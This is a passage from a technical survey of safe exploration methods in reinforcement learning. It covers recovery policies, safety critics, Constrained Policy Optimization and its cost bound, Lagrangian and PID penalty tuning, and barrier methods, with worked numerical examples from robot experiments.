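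The ratio does not show how much harm a method did. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 violations. Violations were rare or absent in the two simplest navigation tasks but continued in the others.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method, but the test included only three runs per method and two comparison methods. One ignored safety, and the other penalised the task policy during training when the estimated risk was too high.

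In the block task, performance fell sharply without the training on recorded failures. It fell much less when the researchers kept that training but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during the task. Most of the information the robot needed about danger therefore came from the recorded data.

### SQRL: learning about failure where it does little harm

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method that collects failures in a more forgiving setting, such as a simulator or a robot moving slowly. The agent learns an easier version of its task there, along with a safety critic based on the same recursive equation. It then learns the real task with the critic in place.

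SQRL has no separate recovery policy. The agent draws several possible actions from its task policy, discards those above the risk threshold and chooses among the rest. If all of them exceed the threshold, it takes the least risky one. In the SQRL experiments, that action typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode.

The critic's training data must be chosen carefully. Early in training the agent behaves almost at random, so even a careful action is often followed by a fall, and a critic trained on all of that data would overestimate the danger of careful actions. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on recent runs in which the critic was already filtering the actions. During this first phase they also favour actions just below the threshold, because these provide the most information about where the boundary lies.

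They tested SQRL in three simulations:

- An agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1 per cent of the time during learning. In a separate test it took the long way with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic.
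- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in the first phase. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but an agent without the critic became better at turning it.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in the second phase stays within the risk limit, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, and the first phase must have covered every state and action that occurs in the second. The walking test probably doesn't meet this coverage assumption, because a robot that walks faster than before is likely to reach states it has never seen. The proof also assumes that every safe state offers an action leading to another safe state. This excludes what Hans and colleagues call supercritical states, such as a car being too close to a wall to stop. Finally, any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above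 some minimum.

### Which action should get the credit?

When the recovery policy intervenes, the learning algorithm has to choose which action to record with the resulting reward and next state. Suppose the task policy proposes moving the gripper right, into a block, and the recovery policy lifts the gripper instead. The reward and next state result from the lift, but the algorithm could record them with either the lift or the proposed move.

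If it records the lift, the task policy gets no information about what happens when it proposes a move to the right. It may keep making the same proposal, and the recovery policy may keep lifting the gripper. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposal. From the task policy's point of view, this amounts to learning in an altered environment, where the next state follows the probabilities

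$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a) \le \epsilon_{\text{risk}}, \\ P(s' \mid s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is the threshold and $a^{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery action. In this environment, proposing a move to the right really does send the gripper up. When the researchers recorded the executed actions instead, the agent rarely managed to extract the block.

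A drawback of this solution is that the task policy never learns that moving right would have toppled the block. If recovery takes little time, proposing an unsafe action can earn almost as much reward as proposing a safe one, so the task policy may be dangerous to run without the recovery policy. The altered environment also changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue informally that the task policy will keep improving, but they assume that both stay fixed.

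*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) looks at the same problem in a different type of algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy with soft actor-critic, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. SafeExplorer builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assumes that the policy being trained chose every action. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. If it treats a recovery action as the task policy's own choice, it adjusts the policy in the wrong direction.

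In SafeExplorer, the recovery policy takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a permitted region $\mathcal{R}$ of postures close to standing upright. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is then a product of three kinds of factor: the task policy's choices inside the region, the recovery policy's choices outside it, and the response of the environment. Only the task policy's choices depend on its parameters $\theta$, so the other factors vanish when one differentiates the logarithm of the product. The gradient of the expected total reward $J$ is therefore

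$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $r(\tau)$ is the total discounted reward for the whole episode, including any steps taken by the recovery policy. Suppose the task policy leaves the region after ten steps, and the robot falls after four steps under the recovery policy. The fall counts against the ten task-policy steps that led to it. The four recovery steps do not change the task policy directly.

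The usual statistical correction, importance sampling, would weight each recovery action by the task policy's likelihood of choosing it divided by the recovery policy's. This fails if the recovery policy is deterministic, because there is then no probability density to divide by. Even where the correction was possible, a version with capped weights lost 40 per cent of the reward on one task.

The two solutions suit different triggers. In Recovery RL, the proposed action triggers the intervention, so it makes sense to record the outcome under that action. In SafeExplorer, the robot's state triggers it, and an action proposed outside the region has no effect, so the credit or blame belongs to earlier actions. Daneshmand and colleagues' proof requires a trigger that depends only on the state, so it does not cover Recovery RL's original rule.

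### What SafeExplorer gained

The corrected gradient excludes every recovery step, so it alone does not teach the task policy how to regain balance. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on recoveries that succeeded. For each state where a recovery begins, it replaces the estimated value with one based on the outcome. If the robot returned to the permitted region after $k$ steps, the value is $\gamma^k$ times that of the state where it re-entered. If it fell, the value is the discounted penalty for falling. The permitted region grows during training, so the task policy gradually controls more of the robot's behaviour.

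Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with ten runs each. HalfCheetah moves in a vertical plane, Ant is a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives the average number of falls over all of training.

| Robot | PPO alone | PPO with Recovery RL's relabelling | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
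| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 |

SafeExplorer also matched or exceeded PPO's final reward on all three. On Ant, Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost when it updates the policy, had about as few falls (838) but earned less than half the reward. The researchers moved Recovery RL's relabelling rule into PPO and paired it with a trigger that ignores the proposed action, so the middle column is not a fair test of the original Recovery RL.

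The corrected gradient accounts for only part of the improvement. A version that treated recovery actions as the task policy's own had 11 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times as many on Ant and 3.4 times as many on Go1, but it also lacked the other two additions. On HalfCheetah, the version with only the corrected gradient earned the lowest reward. On Ant, versions that didn't imitate successful recoveries each reached the target reward in at most 2 of 10 runs, while SafeExplorer reached it in all 10.

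The table also leaves out the falls that occurred while the recovery policy itself was learning to stand. When Daneshmand and colleagues include them, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from about 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. For Ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls while training the recovery policy, compared with fewer than 1,000 during task training with that policy. Using the same recovery policy for several tasks would lower the number of falls per task.

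### Learning recovery from demonstrations

A person can instead show the robot how to recover, which avoids trial and error near failure. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot arm that has already learned its task from demonstrations and uses reinforcement learning to improve. People also demonstrate failures and escapes from near-failures. Before each action, a learned model predicts the next few steps and adds up the discounted risk of failure. If the total is too high, the recovery policy acts. The model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns, since new failures are too rare to train the recovery policy well.

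Unlike Recovery RL, Li and colleagues' method records the recovery action. They argue that this speeds up learning if recovery actions are nearly always safe and safe actions are better for the task than risky ones. The second condition may fail when the only way forward is through a narrow gap. They also train with PPO, so Daneshmand and colleagues' objection to mixing two policies' actions seems to apply to their method.

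In three tasks on a real robot arm, including pushing fragile objects near a wall, the method reduced failures that needed human help by an average of 73.1 per cent relative to the comparison runs. Task performance rose by 11.3 per cent.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address a weakness in the critic, which may give a low risk estimate simply because it has never seen anything like the current situation. Their critic outputs a risk estimate and a measure of its own uncertainty,

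$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The neural network produces $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$ for each state and action, where $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty is 1 if $\nu$ is 0.5 and only 0.01 if $\nu$ is 50. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. A common alternative is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree, but running them all slows down the robot's reactions.

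A person steers the robot by remote control from near-failures back to safety, and the recovery policy learns from recordings of this. The policy is trained to keep estimated risk low and stay close to the demonstrated movements. Shithil and Liu tested the method in two simulated tasks and on a real arm inserting a USB plug. The method had 13.4 to 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning. They do not claim any guarantee against violations.

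The uncertainty trigger hands control to the recovery policy in unfamiliar situations, but the demonstrations may not cover those situations either. The recovery policy may then have been trained on no more relevant data than the critic.

### A permitted region based on the recovery policy

In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the task policy may take an action only if the probability of ever failing afterwards is below a limit, assuming the recovery policy takes over from the next step and keeps control. Recovery RL's critic instead estimates the risk of failure when the two policies take turns. RECREG also does not discount later failures, so a failure in 500 steps counts as much as one at the next step.

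The limit applies at every step. If the robot starts somewhere the recovery policy can keep it safe, each permitted action leaves it somewhere the recovery policy can still do so with high probability. The designer divides an overall risk limit $\epsilon$ among the steps so that their limits add up to no more than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent and an episode has 1,000 steps, each step could have a limit of 0.001 per cent. Checking a risk that small requires either a very accurate model or an enormous amount of data.

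RECREG can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring a robot that has touched waste to go through a washing station before it enters a clean room. A small program called an automaton tracks the relevant history and adds it to the state.

The strength of Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee depends on prior knowledge. If the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to actions, the guarantee holds from the first episode. If the agent must estimate this from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. Without a model, the agent must learn the critic as it goes, and the guarantee is that learning will converge. Even the full guarantee permits failures. A limit of 1 per cent allows an average of up to ten failures in 1,000 episodes. For larger simulated problems, they use a learned model of the environment, so the guarantee depends on that model being well calibrated.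 They report fewer violations in these problems than similar methods produce.

### When the recovery policy cannot recover

All these methods that hand over control depend on the recovery policy working when needed. In the maze and block extraction tasks, most of Recovery RL's violations happened when the recovery policy was already active, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed anyway. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the critic could be used to call a human supervisor instead. But they also note that these figures count late warnings as recovery failures, and a person warned one step before a collision could do little to prevent it. On the surgical robot, by contrast, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger.

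Daneshmand and colleagues measured recovery more directly by replaying it from states that trained policies had reached. Recovery succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah and Go1 but only 70 to 91 per cent on Ant. SafeExplorer was at the top of the Ant range, with 91.3 per cent of interventions ending without a fall. Each setting was represented by a single run, so it is unclear how much these rates vary between runs.

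A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and kept the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training. However, the test covers only the starting states chosen for it, and the task policy may bring the robot into other states as training changes it.

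### Where the examples of failure come from

Recovery RL also needs someone to supply examples of failure. For the surgical robot, the researchers deliberately steered the instrument towards obstacles, which produced violations in 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps. This was acceptable with plastic obstacles in a laboratory, but nobody could collect such data on a patient.

In the block task, Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. The smaller set contained about 18 violations, if they were as common as in the larger one. Reducing the variety of violations is harder, because the critic has to learn about each way of failing. Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend examples that violate the constraint in different ways, and these can come from other tasks in the same environment.

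Some failures are too serious to cause deliberately even once. A simulator can provide examples of these failures if it reproduces the danger accurately. Another option is to train the critic on human takeovers, as Kahn and colleagues did, though takeovers are an unreliable sign of danger.

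## Constrained Policy Optimization: how the size of an update limits future risk

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) acts earlier than a recovery policy, which steps in while the agent is acting. CPO applies when the learning algorithm turns a batch of experience into a new policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that if the new policy stays close to the old one, its expected cost can exceed the safety budget only by a limited amount. The designer can therefore calculate a limit on the new policy's expected cost before the agent uses it. This limit depends on three numbers and is very loose at the settings researchers normally use.

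### Judging a new policy from old data

Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction in 99 per cent of runs, and the corridor to the right passes an open staircase. After 1,000 runs, the robot has taken the right-hand corridor about ten times. If it fell once, the best guess for the risk there is 10 per cent, but the true figure could easily be 2 or 30 per cent. This uncertainty hardly matters under the old policy, because the robot would fall in only 0.02 to 0.3 per cent of all runs. Under a new policy that turns right half the time, it would fall in 1 to 15 per cent of runs.

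The usual statistical correction does not help much. It weights each recorded right turn by how many times more often the new policy would make it, which here is 50. Ten runs then count as 500, and the weighting also magnifies any chance variation in those ten. If the robot has to turn right at two such junctions in a row, the weight is 2,500, and 1,000 old runs would probably contain no examples of this.

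If the new policy turns right in 2 per cent of runs instead of 1, the weight is only 2 and the risk lies between 0.04 and 0.6 per cent. Old data are therefore informative about policies that behave much like the old one, and CPO limits each update to such policies.

### Deriving the limit

Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected discounted cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) - V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then goes back to following $\pi$. An exact formula links the costs of an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$:

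$$J_c(\pi') - J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\left[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns an average per step into a total for the episode. The agent has no data from $d^{\pi'}$ because it has not used the new policy yet.

CPO uses $d^{\pi}$, the distribution of states that the old policy visited, in place of the new policy's distribution. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest expected cost advantage, which is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any one state. The error from this substitution is at most $\epsilon$ times the total difference between the two distributions.

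Achiam and colleagues limit that difference as follows:

$$\left\lVert d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\right\rVert_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\right].$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a given state. If the old policy takes each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the new one takes them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.05. It can be thought of as the chance that the two policies take different actions at that step when their random draws are matched to agree as often as possible. After a different action, every later state may differ too, which is why the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears again.

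A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects this distance to the KL divergence. If the average KL divergence between the policies is at most $\delta$, their average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$J_c(\pi') \le J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\epsilon\cdot\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

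The agent can estimate the first two terms from old data, and CPO accepts a new policy only if their sum is within the safety budget $d$. The last term simplifies, and the result is

$$J_c(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The excess does not build up from one update to the next, because the agent measures its current cost again each time. But the result assumes that the cost estimates are exact and that some nearby policy meets the estimated constraint.

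### Two examples

The table shows the extra cost that the formula permits when $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | KL limit $\delta$ | Extra cost beyond the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 56 |

Suppose a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, so that expected cost is the probability of failure, apart from discounting. With a budget of 0.05, the upper bound on expected cost is 0.09 in the first row and 14.05 in the second. The second bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Most of the difference comes from the discount factor, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes $(1-\gamma)^2$ a hundred times smaller.

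The last row uses the discount factor and KL limit from Achiam and colleagues' experiments, which had budgets between 0.1 and 10. They do not report $\epsilon$, so 56 is only an illustration, but the true $\epsilon$ would have to be far smaller than 0.01 for the guarantee to be useful at those budgets. The guarantee is a little more informative when the agent can incur a cost at every step. With a cost of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total can reach 100, so an excess of 14 at least rules out the worst policies.

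A designer can tighten the limit by reducing $\delta$, but $\delta$ sits under a square root, so halving the extra cost requires a $\delta$ four times smaller. For small updates, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the network's parameters, so dividing $\delta$ by four halves the length of each step, and the agent needs about twice as many steps to travel the same distance. Each step also needs a fresh batch of data, which in Achiam and colleagues' experiments was 50,000 or 100,000 time steps. If training previously took 100 updates, the extra 100 would need another 5 to 10 million time steps. Reducing the excess in the second row from 14 to 0.04 would take a $\delta$ about 120,000 times smaller and about 350 times as many updates.

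Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that adds a safety allowance to the estimated cost, in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the first policy is safe, this update keeps every later one safe. They expected its steps to be too small in practice, so CPO replaces the allowance with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, known as a trust region.

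A trust region can allow large policy changes in rarely visited states, including those where near-failures happen, because $\delta$ limits only the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visited. If the robot spends 0.1 per cent of its time beside the staircase, the KL divergence there can be as high as 10 without exceeding an overall limit of 0.01. The new policy could then always take an action there that the old policy took less than once in 20,000 times. The formula remains correct despite such a change, because $\epsilon$ covers every state.

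### How CPO carries out an update

Finding the best policy within these limits exactly would be too slow for a neural network. CPO therefore treats reward and cost as straight lines around the current parameters $\theta_k$ and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve, and solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

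The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of reward and cost, $c$ is the current cost minus the budget, and $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The linear estimates are good approximations near the old policy because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a method built on CPO, points out, they have the same value and slope as the true quantities there.

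Suppose the network has just two parameters, and the trust region allows a step of length 0.2. Each unit increase in the first parameter adds 1 to both the reward and the cost, while each unit increase in the second adds 0.5 to the reward and nothing to the cost. Without a cost constraint, the best step raises the first by 0.18 and the second by 0.09, which increases the reward by 0.22. If the current cost is only 0.1 below its limit, CPO raises the first parameter by 0.1 and uses the rest of the step to raise the second by 0.17. The reward then increases by 0.19, only slightly less than without the constraint.

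Now suppose an earlier mistake has left the cost 0.3 above the budget. No step of length 0.2 can bring the cost back within budget, so CPO ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest. This recovery step only changes the policy's parameters and does not involve a recovery policy. In both cases, CPO then checks the step against the sampled data and shortens it if necessary.

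Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent earned reward by running in a wide circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The agents were a point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, which was tested only on the circle task. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every case, and almost exactly at the limit for the point agent. An algorithm without a constraint exceeded the limit, which confirms that reward and safety conflicted in these tasks. The results are averages over 5 or 10 runs, so individual runs could have gone well over the limit even when the average met it.

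In most of these experiments, Achiam and colleagues also penalized near-failures. The original cost was 1 for each step in an unsafe state, so close calls added nothing to it. To build in a margin, they trained a second network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added that probability to the cost. States likely to lead to a violation then had a higher cost even if the agent avoided the violation. The added term lowered the true cost and made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO still came close to meeting the constraint.

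### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating danger

The prediction network in CPO can be wrong in either direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, combine CPO's limit on updates with a safety critic that is deliberately pessimistic. Like the critic in Recovery RL, it learns the risk of each action from the risk at the next step, but its training loss has an additional term:

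$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]\Big).$$

The data $\mathcal{D}$ are the agent's recorded states and actions. Training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimated risk of actions in the record. If the critic stored a separate number for each state and action, one full round of training would change an estimate by $\alpha(p/q - 1)$, where $p$ is how often the policy chooses the action and $q$ is how often the action appears in the record. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so if the policy chooses an action 30 per cent of the time but the action makes up 20 per cent of the record, its estimated risk would rise by 0.25.

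This discourages the agent from choosing actions with little evidence behind them. However, an action that the policy chooses 10 per cent of the time and that makes up 20 per cent of the record would lose 0.25. The critic's estimates are therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's choices, but not necessarily for each action.

When the agent acts, it filters its policy's proposals much as SQRL does, drawing again, up to 100 times, if the critic's estimate is above a threshold. Here, though, the threshold moves with experience. It equals

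$$(1-\gamma)\,(d - \hat{p}),$$

where $d$ is the largest acceptable probability of failure and $\hat{p}$ is the failure rate in the previous epoch, or round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.05$, an epoch with failures in 1 per cent of episodes gives a threshold of 0.0004. After an epoch with 4 per cent, the threshold is 0.0001. After one with 8 per cent it is negative, so no action can pass and the agent always takes the least risky one it finds. The agent thus becomes more careful after a bad epoch without waiting for its policy to improve.

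### What the critic's guarantee is worth

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each update. The bound contains the same excess term as CPO's, plus an allowance for sampling error, minus $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. If $\Delta$ is large enough, the last term cancels the excess.

It cannot do so at the settings they used in their experiments. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the only value of $\epsilon$ they can prove, the excess is about 2,800. Cancelling it would require a $\Delta$ of at least 28, but $\Delta$ cannot be more than 2 because all risks lie between 0 and 1. The proof shows how pessimism and small updates work together, but it puts no useful limit on the failure probability in these experiments, so the evidence for the method comes from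 its experimental results.

They tested it in five simulated domains:

| Agent | Task | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Reach a goal without getting caught in traps | Spending too many steps in traps |
| Car | The same, with more complex steering | The same |
| Robot arm | Push an upright block to a target | The block topples |
| Robot arm | Push a block to a target | The block leaves a marked area |
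| Laikago, a four-legged robot | Walk as fast as possible | The robot falls |

The walking robot started with a policy that could already stand. The comparison methods included CPO, an algorithm without constraints, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a method that uses disagreement among 20 critics as a warning sign. Compared with earlier safe exploration methods, Conservative Safety Critics earned similar or higher rewards and, in its best result, reduced the failure rate by 50 per cent. CPO and the 20-critic method also got close to zero failures eventually, but took longer. Each method had only four runs.

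A smaller failure budget led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with a budget of zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, before the critic had learned much. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that zero failures is impossible if only failures carry a signal, because the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn. Outside data can provide some of this information in advance. When they gave each method 1,000 examples from the car task, labelled safe or unsafe, all the methods failed less often, and theirs improved markedly.

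### A signal before the failure

In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments, the car has a health counter that drops by 1 for every step in a trap, and the car fails when the counter reaches zero. The critic received a signal only at zero in the main experiments, but in an appendix they gave it a penalty at every step in a trap.

This change lets the critic learn from near-failures. Suppose a car starts with 25 points of health, spends 22 steps in a trap and gets out with 3 points left. The original signal is the same as if the car had never gone near a trap. The continuous signal records 22 penalties, so the critic can learn where the car was losing health before any car has failed there.

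Bharadhwaj and colleagues report significantly fewer failures than with the comparison methods, but they do not say how much the extra signal contributed. They also call this test easier than the original. It requires a measurement that falls steadily as failure approaches, and many dangers have no such measurement. For example, a sensor that registers only whether a block is standing would miss a wobble that nearly toppled it.

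### The Lagrangian method: putting a price on cost

CPO and the conservative critic both limit the size of each update. The Lagrangian method, which is simpler and very common, subtracts cost from reward at an adjustable rate. It solves

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\; J_r(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi_\theta)-d\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and the multiplier $\lambda$ is what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of constraint violation. After each batch of data, the algorithm adds a fraction of the excess cost $J_c - d$ to the price. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, but never goes below zero.

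An adjustable penalty helps because the right value can be difficult to guess in advance. When Achiam and colleagues gave their four-legged robot a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, it incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

The drawback is that the penalty weight adjusts late. Suppose pursuing reward raises the cost by 4 units per update, and each unit of weight lowers it by 1, so a weight of 4 keeps the cost steady. In each round, the algorithm adds half of the cost's current excess over the limit to the weight. The second and third columns of the table show the result. The last two show the same system when the weight is this running total plus half of the current excess.

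| Round | Excess cost (basic rule) | Price (basic rule) | Excess cost (added term) | Price (added term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | −2.8 | 6.9 | −1 | 4 |
| 7 | −5.6 | 4.1 | −1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −5.7 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | −2.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 |

Under the basic rule, the penalty weight keeps rising until the cost is back within the limit. By then the weight is twice as high as it should be, and the agent becomes far too cautious. The weight then falls for as long as the cost stays under the limit, and reaches zero just before the next violation begins.

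Achiam and colleagues saw a related problem in their comparison. The four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier kept the point agent safe but could reduce its reward substantially. CPO avoids this delay because it calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update.

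### Damping the price

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the price as an engineer would treat a thermostat. Adding up past errors is known as integral control, and it often swings back and forth if nothing damps it. They write the learning process in continuous time as

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0,$$

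where $x$ stands for the policy's parameters, $g$ is the excess cost and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the price adjusts. A weight on a spring follows the same kind of equation. The last term pulls the cost back to the budget, and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. With too little friction, the system overshoots and swings back.

Their remedy is a PID controller, which sets the Lagrange multiplier using three terms. The proportional term responds to the current excess, as in the last two columns of the table. It adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$ in the equation, where $\beta$ is the term's strength, and so increases friction in the direction in which the cost changes. The integral term is the basic rule. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it is the only one that can raise the multiplier in response to an approaching violation, while the agent is still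 within budget. However, Stooke and colleagues warn that it may also make learning unstable.

In one simulated task, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the controller damped swings that lasted throughout training under the basic rule. Stooke and colleagues also tested it more widely on Safety Gym, a benchmark where simple Lagrangian methods had already matched or outperformed CPO. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same kind of controller when training a policy to avoid collisions.

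Damping does not always solve the problem. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID controller on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of controller settings kept the costs reasonably steady. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines methods that use a neural network to learn a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, which makes the swings worse. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, with the basic rule and PID as special cases. Its tests were all in simulation.

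No controller of this kind can guarantee that every policy in training will stay within the safety limit, because it learns the right penalty weight partly from violations. The standard proofs concern the final policy and assume that the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy does. As Stooke and colleagues note, the agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

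### Barriers: making the last of the budget expensive

Barrier methods aim to keep every update feasible, meaning within the budget. They add a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\; J_r(\pi_\theta) + \eta\,\log\big(d - J_c(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

The barrier penalizes each additional unit of cost at a rate of $\eta/(d - J_c)$. With $\eta = 1$, the penalty per unit is 0.1 when 10 units of the budget remain, 1 when 1 unit remains, and 10 when 0.1 units remain. Because the penalty is already high when the budget is nearly used up, it responds to near-failures, whereas a Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over budget.

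As with CPO, the barrier keeps training safe only if the agent takes smaller steps. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a barrier of this kind and requires steps small enough that the agent cannot cross the limit before the barrier pushes it back. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) describes a similar method, LB-SGD, that stays within its constraints with high probability. This guarantee requires a safe starting point, enough samples, and step sizes that follow a prescribed rule.

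The initial policy must be within the cost limit, because the logarithm is undefined for a policy that exceeds it. Stooke and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised agent may start above the limit, and that noisy cost estimates can make a safe agent appear to exceed it.

A fixed barrier also leaves part of the budget unused. If the agent could gain 2 units of reward for each extra unit of cost, it stops where the barrier penalty grows by 2 per unit of cost. With $\eta = 1$, that point is half a unit short of the limit. A smaller $\eta$ narrows this gap but makes the barrier steeper close to the limit. *CSPO* (2026) describes the same trade-off in interior-point policy optimization, an earlier method that adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO.

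### A barrier that moves

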